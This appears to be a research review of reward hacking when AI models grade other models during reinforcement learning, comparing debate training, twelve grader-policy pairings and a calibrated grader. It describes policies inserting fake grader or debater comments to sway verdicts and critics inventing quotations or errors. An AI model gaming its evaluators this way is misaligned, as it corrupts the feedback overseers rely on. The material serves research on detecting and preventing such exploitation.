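*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured a frozen grader's accuracy throughout reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the grader was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They worked on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers kept out of training. The grader could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level but soon passed it, and from then on it was learning from a grader weaker than itself.

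In the baseline, the grader read the policy's solution and judged eight times whether the final answer was right. The reward was the fraction of times it judged the answer right.

The researchers summarized the grader's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for one that is always wrong. It can be written as

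$$\mathrm{MCC}=J\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $J$ is Youden's J, $s$ is the share of answers that are right and $q$ the share that the grader accepts. On a single prompt, this is the same factor by which random errors shrink the gradient in standard GRPO.

The MCC can change even if both error rates stay the same. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 when 65% of answers are right, 0.68 at 75% and 0.56 at 90%. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked between 73% and 77% in the main runs, so this effect was probably small. You also can't tell from a falling MCC which kind of error has become more common.

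In the baseline, the MCC declined steadily while the reward kept rising. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy had begun to insert comments written as if they came from the grader or an opposing debater. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. Training selected for these comments, which have no use except to influence the verdict. The grader's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

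The habit also carried over easily to new problems. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the gap between training and validation reward grew much less for a policy trained with the AI grader than for one trained on exact rewards, which overfitted badly. They suggest that a language model's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in their multiplication experiment, where a wrong answer spread when the grader accepted it on every problem.

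### Adding a critic

In the debate version, a critic argues against the solution before the grader decides. The same model writes both the solution and the critique. If the solution receives a reward of $r$, the critique receives $1-r$, so the critic gains by exposing mistakes that the grader would have missed. The grader stays frozen, but the critic learns along with the policy. Training the critic seems to matter, because early experiments with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.

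With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained near that level, while training on the answer key peaked at 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop the baseline run.

Comparing runs by training step somewhat favors debate. Debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions, so the policy changed more slowly. This slower change may explain part of the delay in the grader's decline.

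Kenton and colleagues also weakened the grader by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Its accuracy then fell fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the solver could reply to the critic. When the solver could reply, the weakened grader trained a policy almost as accurate as the one trained by the ordinary grader with a critic. The weakened grader's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

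The critic can exploit the grader too. Without a word limit, critiques grew long and won on almost every prompt because the grader favoured longer ones, so the main runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. With the weakened grader, the critic often invented quotations or errors, and the grader tended to accept them. The researchers think training with debate would end in such exploitation unless something restrains the debaters.

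### Twelve pairings of policy and grader

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether the decline depends on how far the grader's ability exceeds the policy's, or on the grader itself. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on grade-school word problems, using eight graders in twelve policy-grader pairings. Each grader saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and the policy's reward was based on the probability the grader gave to "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

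Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the grader accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked the share of wrong answers that scored above it. The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Grader | Policy | AUC before training | False positive rate before | False positive rate, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
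|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
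| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 53.9% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 43% |

The smaller policy started at 33% accuracy on new problems and the larger one at 61%. The false positive rate rose in every pairing. In four pairings it reached 98% or 99%, so J at that threshold could be at most 0.02 even if the grader had accepted every correct answer. Before training, J had been between 0.25 and 0.37 for those graders.

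A grader's starting error rate was an imperfect predictor of its final one. Three graders began with false positive rates between 26% and 29% on the smaller policy's answers and ended at 76%, 86% and 89%. Overall, the rate rose less for more accurate graders. The correlation between AUC and the size of the rise was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger grader also gave fewer false positives.

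The gap in ability between grader and policy predicted less than the grader's own accuracy did. The 3-billion-parameter grader had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter grader had over the larger one, but its false positive rate got halfway from its starting value to 100% about 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effects of accuracy and the gap statistically. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment barely covers the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied, in which a weaker model judges a stronger one.

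The wrong answers that graders accepted contained no keyword or impersonation. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy set out the sum correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest grader accepted it. Errors like this were about as common under strong graders as under weak ones.

Training on the right answers with the same settings raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance. The AI graders therefore can't fully explain why the smaller policy failed to improve under them, but the weakest graders can fully explain why its accuracy collapsed to 2% or 9%.

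### Better policies make subtler mistakes

Some of the rise in false positives could happen without selection. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that graders have more trouble catching errors in stronger models' answers. Their comparison involved no reinforcement learning, so none of the models had learned to produce answers that the graders would accept. A stronger model's wrong answers presumably contain fewer obvious faults.

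A policy that improves during training could therefore become harder to grade even if it never exploits the grader. This kind of drift does tend in one direction. The explanation fits the fluent slips on word problems better than it fits the impersonation in the debate baseline. It doesn't explain the runs in which accuracy collapsed, since those policies were getting worse at the task.

### A grader that marked more items as failed

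A change in a grader's verdicts doesn't by itself show a change in its accuracy. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for virtual try-on (producing a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment). In one run, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each request and checked the image against it. The rubric reward peaked near iteration 40 and was declining by iteration 60. Over the same period, the share of rubric items marked as failed rose from 3% to 15%.

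If $u$ is the share of items that the images truly fail, $a$ the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate, the share marked as failed is

$$(1-a)\,u+b\,(1-u)$$

Suppose the grader misses 60% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of the other items. If true failures rise from 5% to 36% of items and the grader doesn't change, the share marked as failed rises from 3% to 15%. The same increase would occur if the images always failed 20% of items and the grader went from catching 11% of failures to catching 71%. Later requests may also have led to stricter rubrics.

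Worse images are the more likely explanation for the rise in failed items. Ikezogwo and colleagues separately counted visible errors with GPT-5, and that count also rose slightly after iteration 40. Selection would instead have made the grader pass more items. Only gold labels on individual items could settle which explanation is right.

### A grader that kept its accuracy

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a run in which the grader did not get worse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics for 100 steps. The grader was a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer that estimates the probability that a final answer is correct. Before training, they adjusted these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other models so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 would be right.

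The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards reached 72.8%, so the improvement came from the grader's information.

The gap between average reward and accuracy can stay flat while the grader gets worse, because the two kinds of error can cancel. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and right answers earn 0.90 on average while wrong ones earn 0.08. The average reward is about 4.6 points below accuracy. If right answers later earn 0.85 and wrong ones 0.20, the gap is still about 4.5 points, although wrong answers earn more than twice as much. But Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured false positives directly in a second run, on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9% to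 10% over 50 steps.

That second run does show drift without selection. The grader's probabilities had been slightly too low on the full set of problems, but on the hard ones they averaged 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right. The researchers had fitted the adjustment on problems of mixed difficulty, and it didn't carry over to the hard ones. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 3.1 for a policy trained on the answer key for the same problems.

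Each training setting had one run, and the researchers' company built the grader, so the result needs independent replication.

### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues, baseline | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition-style mathematics | Grade-school word problems | Competition mathematics |
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.7B |
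| Grader | Smaller than the policy, reasons in writing | 0.6B to 8B, answers with one word | 26B, trained to output probabilities |
| Answers per step | – | 64 | 256 |
| Steps | – | 150 to 250 | 100 |
| Grader during training | MCC falls | False positives rise to 47–99% | No clear deterioration |

A short run can't fully explain why the stable grader stayed stable. In all twelve of Wang's pairings, which used a similar learning rate, the false positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% by about step 50. The grader's size relative to its policy isn't a sufficient explanation either. The stable grader was about 15 times as large as its policy, but Qwen2.5-7B had about the same size advantage over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and Qwen's false positive rate almost tripled in that pairing.

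The grader's accuracy is a more likely explanation. On the policy's own answers during training, the stable grader had an AUC of 0.956, while none of the others exceeded 0.885 even before training began. This matches the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the exploitation rate rose under a weak grader but not under a strong one. Calibration probably wasn't decisive. A second grader, built on the same 27-billion-parameter model but without the added output layer, had twice the calibration error and underrated answers throughout, yet training with it still raised the policy's accuracy to 75.5%.

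The training algorithm may also have helped. Wang divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which magnifies small differences in the grader's scores for answers that are all wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division, so groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, which made up 57% of the total, had little influence. Nobody has tested the same grader with and without this division.

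A strong grader may only postpone the decline in accuracy. The false positive rate rose more slowly under Qwen2.5-7B than under the weaker graders, but 100 steps are weak evidence of what would happen in a run of several thousand.

### What to measure

The most informative check is to obtain gold labels for the policy's current responses at regular intervals, using the same prompts each time because a change in difficulty can change the error rates by itself. The false positive and false negative rates should be reported separately, because measures that combine them, such as accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) or the average gap between reward and truth, can hide a rise in false positives.

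Checking only the verdicts that gave credit isn't enough to compute a false positive rate, which is a share of all unmet criteria. If the grader credits a share $c$ of responses, $d$ is the share of those credits that are wrong, and $g$ is the share of its rejections that are wrong, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{c\,d}{c\,d+(1-c)(1-g)}$$

Suppose that early in training the grader credits 60% of responses on the kettle criterion "unplug and rinse twice". An audit finds that 20% of the credits and 10% of the rejections are wrong, which gives a false positive rate of 25%. Later the grader credits 80% of responses, and 45% of the credits and still 10% of the rejections are wrong, which gives a false positive rate of 67%. The share of responses receiving credit has risen by 20 percentage points, while the share that meet the criterion has fallen from 52% to 46%.

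Error rates need to be measured separately for each criterion, because a sharp rise on one can disappear in the average over a whole rubric. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of credits that are wrong, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 290 audited credits at each of the two checkpoints. Rubrics written for a single prompt don't provide that many verdicts per criterion, so auditors would have to group similar criteria, such as those that require two things at once or those that prohibit something.

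Two comparisons help identify why a grader's false positive rate has risen. Regrading a fixed set of old responses shows whether the grader has changed, which can happen when a company updates the model behind an online service. Grading the wrong answers of an equally capable policy trained on other rewards shows how much of the rise comes from subtler mistakes. If the false positive rate is high only on the policy trained on this grader's rewards, selection is the likely cause.
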